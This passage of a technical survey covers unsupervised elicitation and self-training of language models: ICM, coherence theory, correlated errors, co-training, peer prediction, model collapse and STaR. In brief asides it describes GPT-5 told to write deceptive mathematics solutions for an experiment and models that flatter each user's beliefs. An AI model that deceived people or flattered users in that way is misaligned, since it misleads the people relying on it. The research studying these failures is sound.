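The result depends only moderately on the first eight labels. When all eight were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell somewhat but did not collapse. Starting with a label on every claim, whether random or the model's own first guess, was riskier because the search often got stuck on a poor set of labels.

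ICM fails when nothing leads the model to favor the desired concept. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems containing the word "sun" and asked only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. It would have received the same input and chosen the same labels if they had preferred poems without the word, so its labels could not depend on which preference they chose.

They also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, for a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the chatbot scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so these scores measure agreement with that model's judgments. When they tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average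 than the one trained with ICM. The difference was clearest on two hard test sets, where most of the reward models were close to chance and the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

### How much of the gain comes from coherence?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones. As with random rewards, the gain can't come from the labels, so the examples must help by showing the model the task and its format. The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which made Llama expect a number instead of "True" or "False".

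A better method labels some examples, uses them in the prompt to label others, and removes contradictions after each round. It recovered 83–100% of the same gap without calculating mutual predictability, although labels chosen this way probably become more predictable from one another.

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. ICM's contradiction check for that dataset uses the true labels, because it requires answers to the same question to get the same predicted label if they share a true label. For example, TruthfulQA asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all count as wrong answers. The check requires the same label for all four, so a model that recognizes one as wrong gets the others right too. This is an outside signal, so the 90.9% is not a fair measure of what coherence achieves alone.

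Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on the other two tasks they tried, even with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at around 65% and fell to 60%. As with majority voting, a developer would need true labels to know when to stop.

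The simple unsupervised methods also stopped matching training on true labels when the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Training on true labels gained around 10 percentage points, while the simple methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that small training sets mostly bring out knowledge a model already has, while large ones also add new knowledge.

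### Coherence as joint probability

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. With base-2 logarithms, negative coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the set using the model, so the more coherent a set is, the better the model can compress it.

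Their example has two questions, about which sauce someone uses on burgers and on fries. The model assigns these joint probabilities (simplified by setting very small values to zero):

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo is the least likely answer to each question taken separately, with a probability of 0.30 against 0.35 for each alternative. But mayo for both questions is the most probable pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.30 = −1.74, against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

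Another pair is more accurate on average than the most coherent one, though. If the table gives the true probabilities, answering "mayo" twice gets 0.6 answers right on average, while answering "mustard" and "ketchup" gets 0.7. Maximizing coherence maximizes the chance that every answer is right, not the average number of right answers.

The example also shows how ICM's score can differ from joint probability. Suppose mayo on both had a probability of only 0.01 and the other four pairs had 0.2475 each. Each of the other pairs would then be far more probable than the mayo pair. The mayo pair would still get a perfect mutual predictability score, because each mayo answer makes the other certain, while mustard and ketchup answers predict each other with a probability of only 0.5. A set of falsehoods that strongly predict each other can therefore score highest on mutual predictability even if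 the model considers the set as a whole very unlikely.

To find coherent sets, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, the same procedure that leads a chain of Bayesian learners back to their prior. It repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. In the long run, each set of answers appears in proportion to its joint probability raised to a power β. Setting β above 1 sharpens the distribution over whole sets of answers instead of single ones. The mayo pair appears 30% of the time at β = 1, as in the original model, and 68% of the time at β = 4.

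### What the accuracy bound guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that has some true labels. It chooses the set of answers with the best balance between accuracy on N randomly chosen labeled questions and coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on all the questions is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2χ + log₂ e.

Here χ is the coherence of the completely true set. The more probable the model considers the whole truth, the better the guarantee.

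This requirement is hard to meet. If a tenth of the questions have true labels, then even ignoring the smaller terms, the bound is above zero only when describing the true set takes fewer than N/4 bits, or 0.025 bits per question. The model would have to give each true answer an average probability of over 98%, given the true answers before it, and a model that accurate would have little need for the method.

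ICM uses no true labels, so N is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that pretraining takes the place of the labels because the model has already learned from a great deal of true text. They also point out that using the pretrained model to measure coherence gives the best worst-case bound of this type, but isn't necessarily the best choice in practice.

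### Is the truth the most coherent set?

One objection is that the search may settle on a conspiracy theory, since conspiracy theories can be very coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict the model's training data, which makes them improbable under the pretrained model. They require the truth to be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from that model, and accept that the search may otherwise end at a coherent falsehood.

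That condition is too weak. Suppose the model gives one false set a probability of 0.4, the true set 0.3, and thirty other sets 0.01 each. The true set has a coherence of −1.74, well above the average of −3.04, but the search picks the false set because its coherence is −1.32. The search is guaranteed to find the truth only if the true set is the most probable one.

Whether the most coherent set of labels is true depends heavily on how consistent different kinds of writers are. Suppose the model has learned from two groups who answer yes-or-no questions about health. Ninety percent are ordinary writers who get each answer right 80% of the time, independently. The other 10% follow a doctrine that is wrong on every question, and they stick to it 99% of the time. The correct answer to each question has a probability of 72%, so majority voting on each question gets them all right. For ten questions,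 the true set of answers has a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.097, and the doctrine's set has 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.090. With an eleventh question, the false set becomes more probable, at 0.090 against 0.077, and each additional question increases the ratio between them.

The same mechanism can also recover the truth when the majority is wrong. If the consistent 10% are experts who are right 99% of the time, and everyone else is right only 40% of the time, each correct answer has a probability of 46%. Majority voting then gets every question wrong, but with four or more questions, the fully correct set of answers is the most probable one. The crucial premise is that people who tell the truth are more consistent than people who share a particular error. This seems plausible for arithmetic, where mistakes vary, but much less so for ideologies or popular myths.

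In their own experiments, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and wrong but convincing ones to hard mathematics problems. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it saw them one at a time, but honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probabilities more than deceptive ones did. The second result supports the premise, although GPT-5 was simply instructed to deceive and was not trained against the test.

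In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues ran Gibbs sampling on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to twelve scientific and four emotional questions. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers moved toward the style of the emotional ones. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the setup where this effect was clearest. The experiment measured style, not accuracy, but it shows that answers can become more alike in ways that don't make them true.

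The theory also assumes that the search reaches the most coherent sets and that the order of the questions doesn't affect the joint probability, which is only roughly true of language models. In tests on GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling only from the current answers sometimes collapsed, so half of the samples came from the original prompt. With the best setting, average accuracy then rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the runs typically peaked around round 20, at an average of 45.9%. Accuracy on separate test questions rose from about 30% to 40%.

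### Tests with features that compete with truth

Most of the successful experiments used convenient datasets. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder ones. It tests probes and the repeated-prompting method that Shrivastava and colleagues had found to work about as well as ICM, but it does not test ICM itself or any method that retrains the model.

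**Salient features.** Each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt said that a professor agreed with a randomly chosen one. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion is probably more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense, so the labels are more likely to follow it instead of correctness.

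A further test used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than correctness. When it asked about correctness, nearly all of them still matched leaning better, and the only exceptions were combinations of many probes. The other methods had found a real and coherent distinction, but not the one the prompt asked about.

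**Unbalanced data.** Canavan and colleagues also asked models to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained instead on easy labeled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, the unsupervised probes did at least as well as with balanced data when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right.

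**Unanswerable questions.** The last dataset mixed mathematics with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the value judgments intermediate scores and spread the mathematics scores widely. Canavan and colleagues calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the mathematics answers. This share would be 50% if the two types had equal distributions and nearly 100% if the method behaved ideally. It was below 60% for every method without true labels for the task, including some that judged the mathematics well, so the models were about as confident on the value judgments as on the mathematics.

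Combining several probes or adding easy labeled examples helped in some cases but not reliably. In real use, developers could easily miss such failures, because they would want these methods most where they have no true labels to check against.

### When is agreement evidence?

Philosophers have long debated whether coherence makes beliefs more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) analyze the question by considering witnesses who agree. Their agreement raises the probability of what they say if each witness is somewhat reliable and independent of the others.

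Suppose each of ten witnesses says "yes" with probability 0.6 if a claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each independent "yes" multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5, so ten raise its probability from 50% to 98%. If nine of the witnesses copy the first, the probability rises only to 60%. If the witnesses say "yes" equally often whether or not the claim is true, their agreement has no effect. Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, prove that even with independent and partly reliable witnesses, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true, all else being equal.

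Coherentists, who hold that beliefs can be justified by how well they fit together, can reply that individual reliability is not always necessary. Imagine two witnesses who each name one of ten suspects. There is a 10% chance that both are honest and well informed, and a 90% chance that both are liars who each pick an innocent person at random. One witness alone is no better than a guess. But honest witnesses always agree, while liars agree only a ninth of the time, so if the two name the same person, the chance that they are honest rises from 10% to 50%. This reply depends on the liars choosing independently. If they settled on a name beforehand, they would always agree too, and agreement would not be evidence of honesty.

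A language model's individual answers are often somewhat reliable. Llama's first guesses in Wen and colleagues' tests were close to chance, which may look like the coherentist's case, but the effect of random examples suggests that the prompts failed to elicit information the model already had. The answers' lack of independence is a bigger problem, because they all come from the same parameters and training data. (Different models can share errors too, though perhaps fewer.) If the errors in 100 answers have an average correlation of 0.2, averaging those answers reduces noise only about as much as averaging five independent ones.

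Coherence methods also revise the labels themselves, as ICM does when it changes labels until they agree. The final agreement is weak evidence that the labels are true, because the search would have produced a fairly coherent set in any case. How much more coherent the winning set is than its best rivals is better evidence, but even that only shows which set is most coherent according to the model.

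Qiu and colleagues add that false ideologies usually fail when they conflict with new observations. This is a good reason to expect coherence to help people who keep observing the world. But new observations are an outside signal, and a loop that only rearranges a model's answers doesn't receive one.

### Should developers train for consistency?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that models should be trained to be consistent across related answers, because many failures are invisible in a single answer. For example, a model may agree with whatever each user believes, and each reply can look reasonable until someone compares them. They propose scoring groups of related answers with a function φ, which is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and adding this score to an ordinary training objective.

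A model that tells one user "yes" and another "no" about the same fact is wrong at least once, so it must be consistent to be right every time. But removing the inconsistency can make the model wrong with both users instead of right with both. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can amplify the tendency to agree with users in models built to study that tendency.

They also warn of degenerate fixed points, such as a model that avoids contradictions by saying very little. To prevent this, they recommend training for consistency alongside objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. The limit would preserve the original model's errors along with its knowledge. Some of their proposals require an outside source of correct answers. For example, to train a model to state its confidence accurately, they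 compare its stated chance of being right with how often it is right.

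## Models that learn from one another

One model's answers aren't independent of each other, so their agreement is limited evidence that they're correct. Separately trained models might make different mistakes, so some self-training loops have models label data for one another, or train them on an answer that the group produces. How much this helps depends on how independent the models' errors are.

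### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed majority votes between two options. If every voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

If three independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, by the earlier formula 3p² − 2p³. With nine voters the figure is 73%, and with 101 it is 98%. But if the voters always agree, the majority is right 60% of the time no matter how many there are.

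Repeated samples from one model can resemble the second case, because voting over many of them only yields the model's most common answer. Another model can help only if it gets different questions wrong.

### How often models share errors

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

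*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, k votes with average correlation φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

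The vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for simulated independent voters with the same error patterns. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is more often than the vote overall but well below the 99.99% that independence would imply.

A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

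Ding (2026) measured agreement within a model and between models on GPQA in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* When at least 80% of 50 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test on 46 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer matched that of each of three Claude models on 48–63% of the questions. The counts of shared wrong answers imply that about 20–45% of these matching answers were wrong. Agreement between models from different companies therefore looks like somewhat better evidence of correctness than a model's agreement with itself. But the sample is tiny, at least two of the Claude models were more accurate than GPT-4.1, and some of the official answers may be wrong.

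Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this chance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving the error rates while ρ stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

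Their measurements on 15 models show a similarly small benefit. With one type of probe on the models' activations, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Correlations between pairs also don't fully determine how a group performs. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, any two of them err independently, and only four patterns of error occur, all equally common. If the patterns are those in which exactly one model or all three are wrong, the majority is right 75% of the time. If they are those in which no model or exactly two are wrong, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

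*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) emphasizes problems that every model gets wrong. It reports that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. No vote among the models could have scored above 94.8%, because a vote can only select an answer that some model gives.

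### Co-training with two views

Co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998, makes errors more independent by giving two learners different information about the same examples. Blum and Mitchell trained the learners to recognize the web pages of university courses. One learner used the words on a page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Both started from a few labeled pages. Each then labeled the new pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set.

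The theory assumes that either view alone is enough to classify a page in principle, and that the views are independent given the label. Among course pages, for example, the link text must not help predict which words are on the page.

Suppose half the pages are course pages, and the link learner labels 70% of each kind correctly. The word "homework" appears on 60% of course pages and 5% of the others. Among the pages the link learner labels "course", the word appears on 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5%. Among the rest, it appears on 21.5%. The wrong labels weaken the pattern but don't reverse it, because the link learner's mistakes are unrelated to the words on the page. With enough unlabeled pages, the text learner can find the correct rule and become far more accurate than 70%. It can then supply better labels to the link learner.

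If the link learner trained on its own labels, its mistakes would depend only on the link text, so they would look like part of the rule. The page learner would have the same problem. In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, which started with 12 labeled pages, co-training reduced the error of the combined classifier from about 11% to 5%.

The starting labels still determine where the loop ends. If the link learner were right only 40% of the time, "homework" would appear on 27% of the pages labeled "course" and 38% of the others, so the text learner would learn the reverse of the truth. When the link learner is right more than half the time, the loop can track the truth because the unlabeled pages provide outside information about which words and links occur together. The expansion theory of self-training relies on a weaker condition of this kind.

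Two language models' answers to the same question are not independent, partly because the models' training data overlap. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) note in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that the developers of GPT, Llama and PaLM all used parts of Common Crawl, a web archive.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. It pays people according to how well their reports help predict other people's reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005.

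Suppose two people review restaurants, half of which are good, and each reviewer's impression is independently right 80% of the time. If one has a good impression, the other does too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The simplest scheme pays each reviewer 1 when their reports match. If the other reviewer is honest, honesty earns 0.68 on average and lying earns 0.32. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither reviewer gains by changing strategy alone. But it is also an equilibrium for both reviewers to always say "good", and then each earns 1.

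In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed fixing this by subtracting the rate at which the two reviewers' reports match on *different* restaurants. Honest reviewers now earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, while two who always say "good" earn 1 − 1 = 0. Always saying "good" is still an equilibrium, since neither reviewer can earn more by changing strategy alone, but it earns less than honesty.

This doesn't prevent informative agreement about the wrong thing. If half the restaurants have red signs and both reviewers call exactly those "good", their reports always match on the same restaurant and match half the time on different ones. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than honest reviewers. Language models with a shared misconception could score well for the same reason.

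### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bring this idea into a self-training loop in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. For each question:

1. Several models respond in a random order, and each sees all the earlier responses. The last response becomes the group answer.
2. For every model except the last, the method computes a score r. This is the log-probability that the model gives to the group answer after seeing its own response, minus the log-probability it gives to the group answer from the question alone.
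3. Each of these models trains on its own response with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). The last model trains on the group answer with full weight.

A response that makes the group answer 20 times as likely has an r of 3.0 and a weight of 0.27, while one that makes it one-twentieth as likely has a weight of 0.73. Peer prediction would reward the first response more, but this method gives it less weight in training. Feng and colleagues explain the larger updates as corrections toward the group answer. However, in their published algorithm each model's training target is its own response, so a larger weight reinforces the response that fits the group answer poorly.

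They tested the method on three small models, Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which trained on the test questions without the answers. The table gives average accuracies for the three models. The comparison method fine-tunes a model on a response that contains the majority answer.

| Test | Before training | Majority-answer training | Peer-predictive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | 15.6% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
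| MATH-500, numeric answers | 26.0% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 64.5% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The gains are modest but appear for every model on every test. No comparison removes the peer-predictive score while keeping the exchange between models, so it is unclear whether the score causes the gains. Such a comparison would be especially useful given how the weights work.

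Feng and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. They let s be a model's ability and v the strength of the group answer as a training signal, both between 0 and 1, and assume that

ds/dt = α(1 − s) × max(v − s, 0)

dv/dt = β(1 − v) × (the highest s in the group),

where α and β are positive constants. Neither ability nor the strength of the group answer can ever fall under these equations. The theorem concludes that every model that starts below the final value of v eventually reaches it.

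The equations also imply that as long as one model starts with some ability, v keeps rising until it reaches 1, so every model becomes perfect. In the experiments, improvement tapered off far below that level on most tests. The second equation assumes that the group answer becomes more accurate, so the theorem doesn't show it. If v measured the strength of agreement instead, the same equations could describe models converging on a shared mistake.

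Feng and colleagues expect the group answer to be better than any single model's answer before training. A majority vote among the three models would not have met this condition, since it was less accurate at that point than Qwen2.5-1.5B alone on all three tests. The last model's answer may be better than a vote, because that model can read the other responses.

### When a network settles

Models can also train on one another's output without selection, for example when developers collect text from the web. Wei and colleagues ask when a network of such generative models returns to a joint fixed point after a small disturbance.

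Suppose that a small change in model B's output changes model A's output by 1.5 times as much, and a change in A's output changes B's by half as much. After one trip around the loop, a change is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times its original size, so it dies out over repeated trips. The loop can therefore be stable even if one model amplifies changes, as long as the other dampens them enough.

With more links, the fixed point can be unstable even when the product of the factors around every cycle is below 1. If two models each respond with a factor of 0.6 to their own output and 0.6 to the other's, a disturbance common to both can grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. Wei and colleagues put upper bounds on all these factors into a matrix. The fixed point is stable if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1.

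A stable fixed point may be just a compromise between the models' data. Suppose all of A's human data give the right answer to a question and all of B's give the wrong one. Each model trains on equal parts of its own human data and the other's output. If a and b are their chances of answering correctly, the fixed point satisfies a = (1 + b)/2 and b = a/2, so a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. If each model instead trains on four parts of the other's output to one part of its own human data, the values are 0.56 and 0.44. More exchange makes the models more alike, but their average accuracy stays at one half.

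Wei and colleagues prove a general version for networks with symmetric links. Their result gives an upper bound on how much the models' outputs can differ at the fixed point, and this bound tightens as the network becomes better connected or the weight on model output increases. In their experiments with four image generators, denser networks usually lost diversity faster.

### When exchange spreads knowledge

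Exchange is more useful when models know different things than when they disagree about the same thing. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a language model on science questions and another on school mathematics, along with shared general text. They then trained both for several more generations on mixtures of the original data and the two models' output. These are the prediction losses for Llama 3.2 1B over 15 generations, where lower is better:

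| Model and task | No model output | Half model output | Only model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

When half of the training data was model output, each model improved on the other's subject and lost little on its own subject. Their outputs also became more alike. On the science prompts, the similarity between their outputs rose from 0.73 to 0.88 (the maximum is 1), while it fell to 0.70 when the models did not exchange outputs.

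Vu and colleagues explain the benefit with a theory of linear models. If a model's original data contain nothing about part of the true rule, its estimate of that part is biased. Other models' output can supply the missing information and remove the bias. But the theory assumes that every model's human data follow the same true rule, apart from random noise. If one model's data were systematically wrong, training on its output would spread the error to other models in the same way.

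The pattern of links also determines whether sampling errors accumulate. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) analyze this in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* They call a source stable if it never retrains, as with natural data or a frozen model. A group of models that receives nothing from a stable source, even indirectly, collapses, meaning that its error grows without bound relative to that of models trained on the same amount of real data. Any model that learns from such a group also collapses.

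This can happen even to a model that gets most of its data from a natural source. Suppose a model's estimate gives a weight of 0.9 to real data and 0.1 to a collapsing model whose squared error grows by one unit per round. The collapsing model's contribution to the estimate's squared error then grows by 0.1² = 0.01 units per round, reaching 10 units after 1,000 rounds.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a frozen model supplies data to four others, directly or indirectly, and none of them collapse. If the first model instead learns from just one of the four, all five collapse, even though one of the five also receives natural data. While the first model was frozen, it kept its initial errors, but they could not grow.

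## Keeping only solutions whose final answer is right

An answer key can correct a mistake that every model in a group shares, because it doesn't come from the models. The simplest loop that uses one has a model write out solutions, discards those with a wrong final answer and trains the model on the rest. This loop can find correct answers that a majority vote would eliminate. But the key covers only the final answer, so the model can also learn bad reasoning that happened to give the right one.

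### How STaR works

The best-known early version is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). Its inspiration was expert iteration, a method for training game-playing programs. STaR starts with a pretrained language model, about ten questions with written-out reasoning (rationales), and thousands of questions with only their final answers. Each round has four steps:

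1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. A program compares each answer with the key and keeps the rationale if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and tries again. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, it joins the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
4. The original pretrained model trains on all the rationales kept in this round. The resulting model starts the next round.

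Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on one task that involved adding two numbers of up to five digits and writing out each step. Before training, it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%. A model trained on 10,000 sums without written-out steps reached 76.3%.

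The other tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a few rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

These scores are low by current standards, but the gains came from only a few human-written rationales. On CommonsenseQA, the small model nearly matched GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and scored 73.0% after training on final answers.

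### From STaR to reinforcement learning

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped the hints and sampled many solutions to each question, 32 for competition mathematics (MATH) and 64 for programming problems (APPS). Their method, ReST-EM, keeps at most ten correct solutions per question so that easy questions don't dominate the training data. With Google's PaLM 2-L, training on the model's own correct solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even when each source supplied one solution per question. Accuracy on MATH reached 41.9% after three rounds. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little.

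The standard method is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out that it works only for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

### Where the loop ends

If the key is right and the program reads answers correctly, the verifier keeps every correct answer and no wrong ones, so a = 1 and b = 0. The one-question rule becomes

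p′ = p / (p + 0) = 1 for any p above zero.

Under these idealized assumptions, one round makes the model always answer correctly, even if a wrong answer was common at first. As before, a question with p = 0 yields no correct solutions to train on, so it stays unsolved.

The loop can also miss very rare successes because it samples only a finite number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, 32 attempts have only a 3% chance of including a correct solution.

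Reinforcement learning often adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, which can stop p before it reaches 1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the endpoint for a common algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). If β is the strength of the penalty and each update is optimal, then

new odds = original odds × exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p)))),

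where p is the success rate in the previous round. (A tiny constant added under the root keeps the formula finite at 0 and 1.) The formula always multiplies the original odds, so the gains don't compound as they did in the one-question model. With β = 1 and a start of 0.2, p jumps to 0.75, then falls back and settles at 0.68. With β = 0.5, it reaches 0.97 in one round and is practically 1 after two.

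Mroueh proves that any fixed point of the success rate is higher than the starting rate, provided the starting rate is strictly between 0 and 1. In a test on GSM8K with a half-billion-parameter model, the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. In a small sample of questions, the rate hardly changed on those with no successes at the start, as the theory predicts.

Unsolved questions can be a large part of the data. In the GSM8K experiment without hints, the final STaR model trained on 25.0% of the training questions, because the loop had no correct solutions to the others. Hints are one way to learn from such questions, although they added little on GSM8K.

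Progress on other questions can also help. Without hints, GPT-J learned addition in stages, and usually did badly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. The longer sums gave almost no signal at first, but learning the shorter ones made them solvable.

### The loop as expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues show that their loop is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the questions and the verdict "correct" are given, and the solution is hidden.

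For one question, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y. The chance P of a correct answer is the sum of π(y) over all solutions that the key accepts. For any distribution q over those accepted solutions, a general inequality for logarithms gives

log P ≥ Σ q(y) log(π(y) / q(y)).

The two steps of each round are:

- **Expectation:** choose q(y) = π(y)/P, which makes the two sides equal. This q contains the accepted solutions in their current proportions, so sampling solutions and discarding the wrong ones approximates it.
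- **Maximization:** hold q fixed and train the model to raise the right-hand side, which means making the accepted solutions more probable.

The right-hand side equals log P before training, and training doesn't lower it. After training, log P is still at least as large as the right-hand side, so log P can't have fallen.

With many questions, the guarantee applies to a total over all of them, so some questions can get worse while others improve. It also assumes unlimited samples and a training step that raises the right-hand side. Even then, the loop may not find the best possible model. A question with P = 0 drops out because no q exists for it.

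The guarantee also does not extend to new questions. On APPS, a second round improved results on the training problems but worsened them on the test problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since there were only 2,342 training problems.

The guarantee also doesn't cover which accepted solutions survive. Suppose a model writes one accepted solution 10% of the time, another 2% of the time and wrong ones otherwise. After an ideal round, it writes the first 83% of the time and the second 17%. The ratio is still five to one, and only chance can change it in later rounds because everything the model writes now matches the answer key. If the more common solution is unsound, the loop has no mechanism for detecting the flaw.

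With finite samples, chance gradually removes variety among accepted solutions, as it does in a loop without a verifier. Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's solutions to questions it trained on converge on a few shared patterns, strongly enough to help identify which questions were in the training set.

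### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The final answers pass the second test for tracking the truth if the answer key does. A different key would have led the same model to different answers, so the loop follows the key, including its mistakes. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The official answer is a train station, but an airport is also an option, and STaR would discard a sensible rationale for it.

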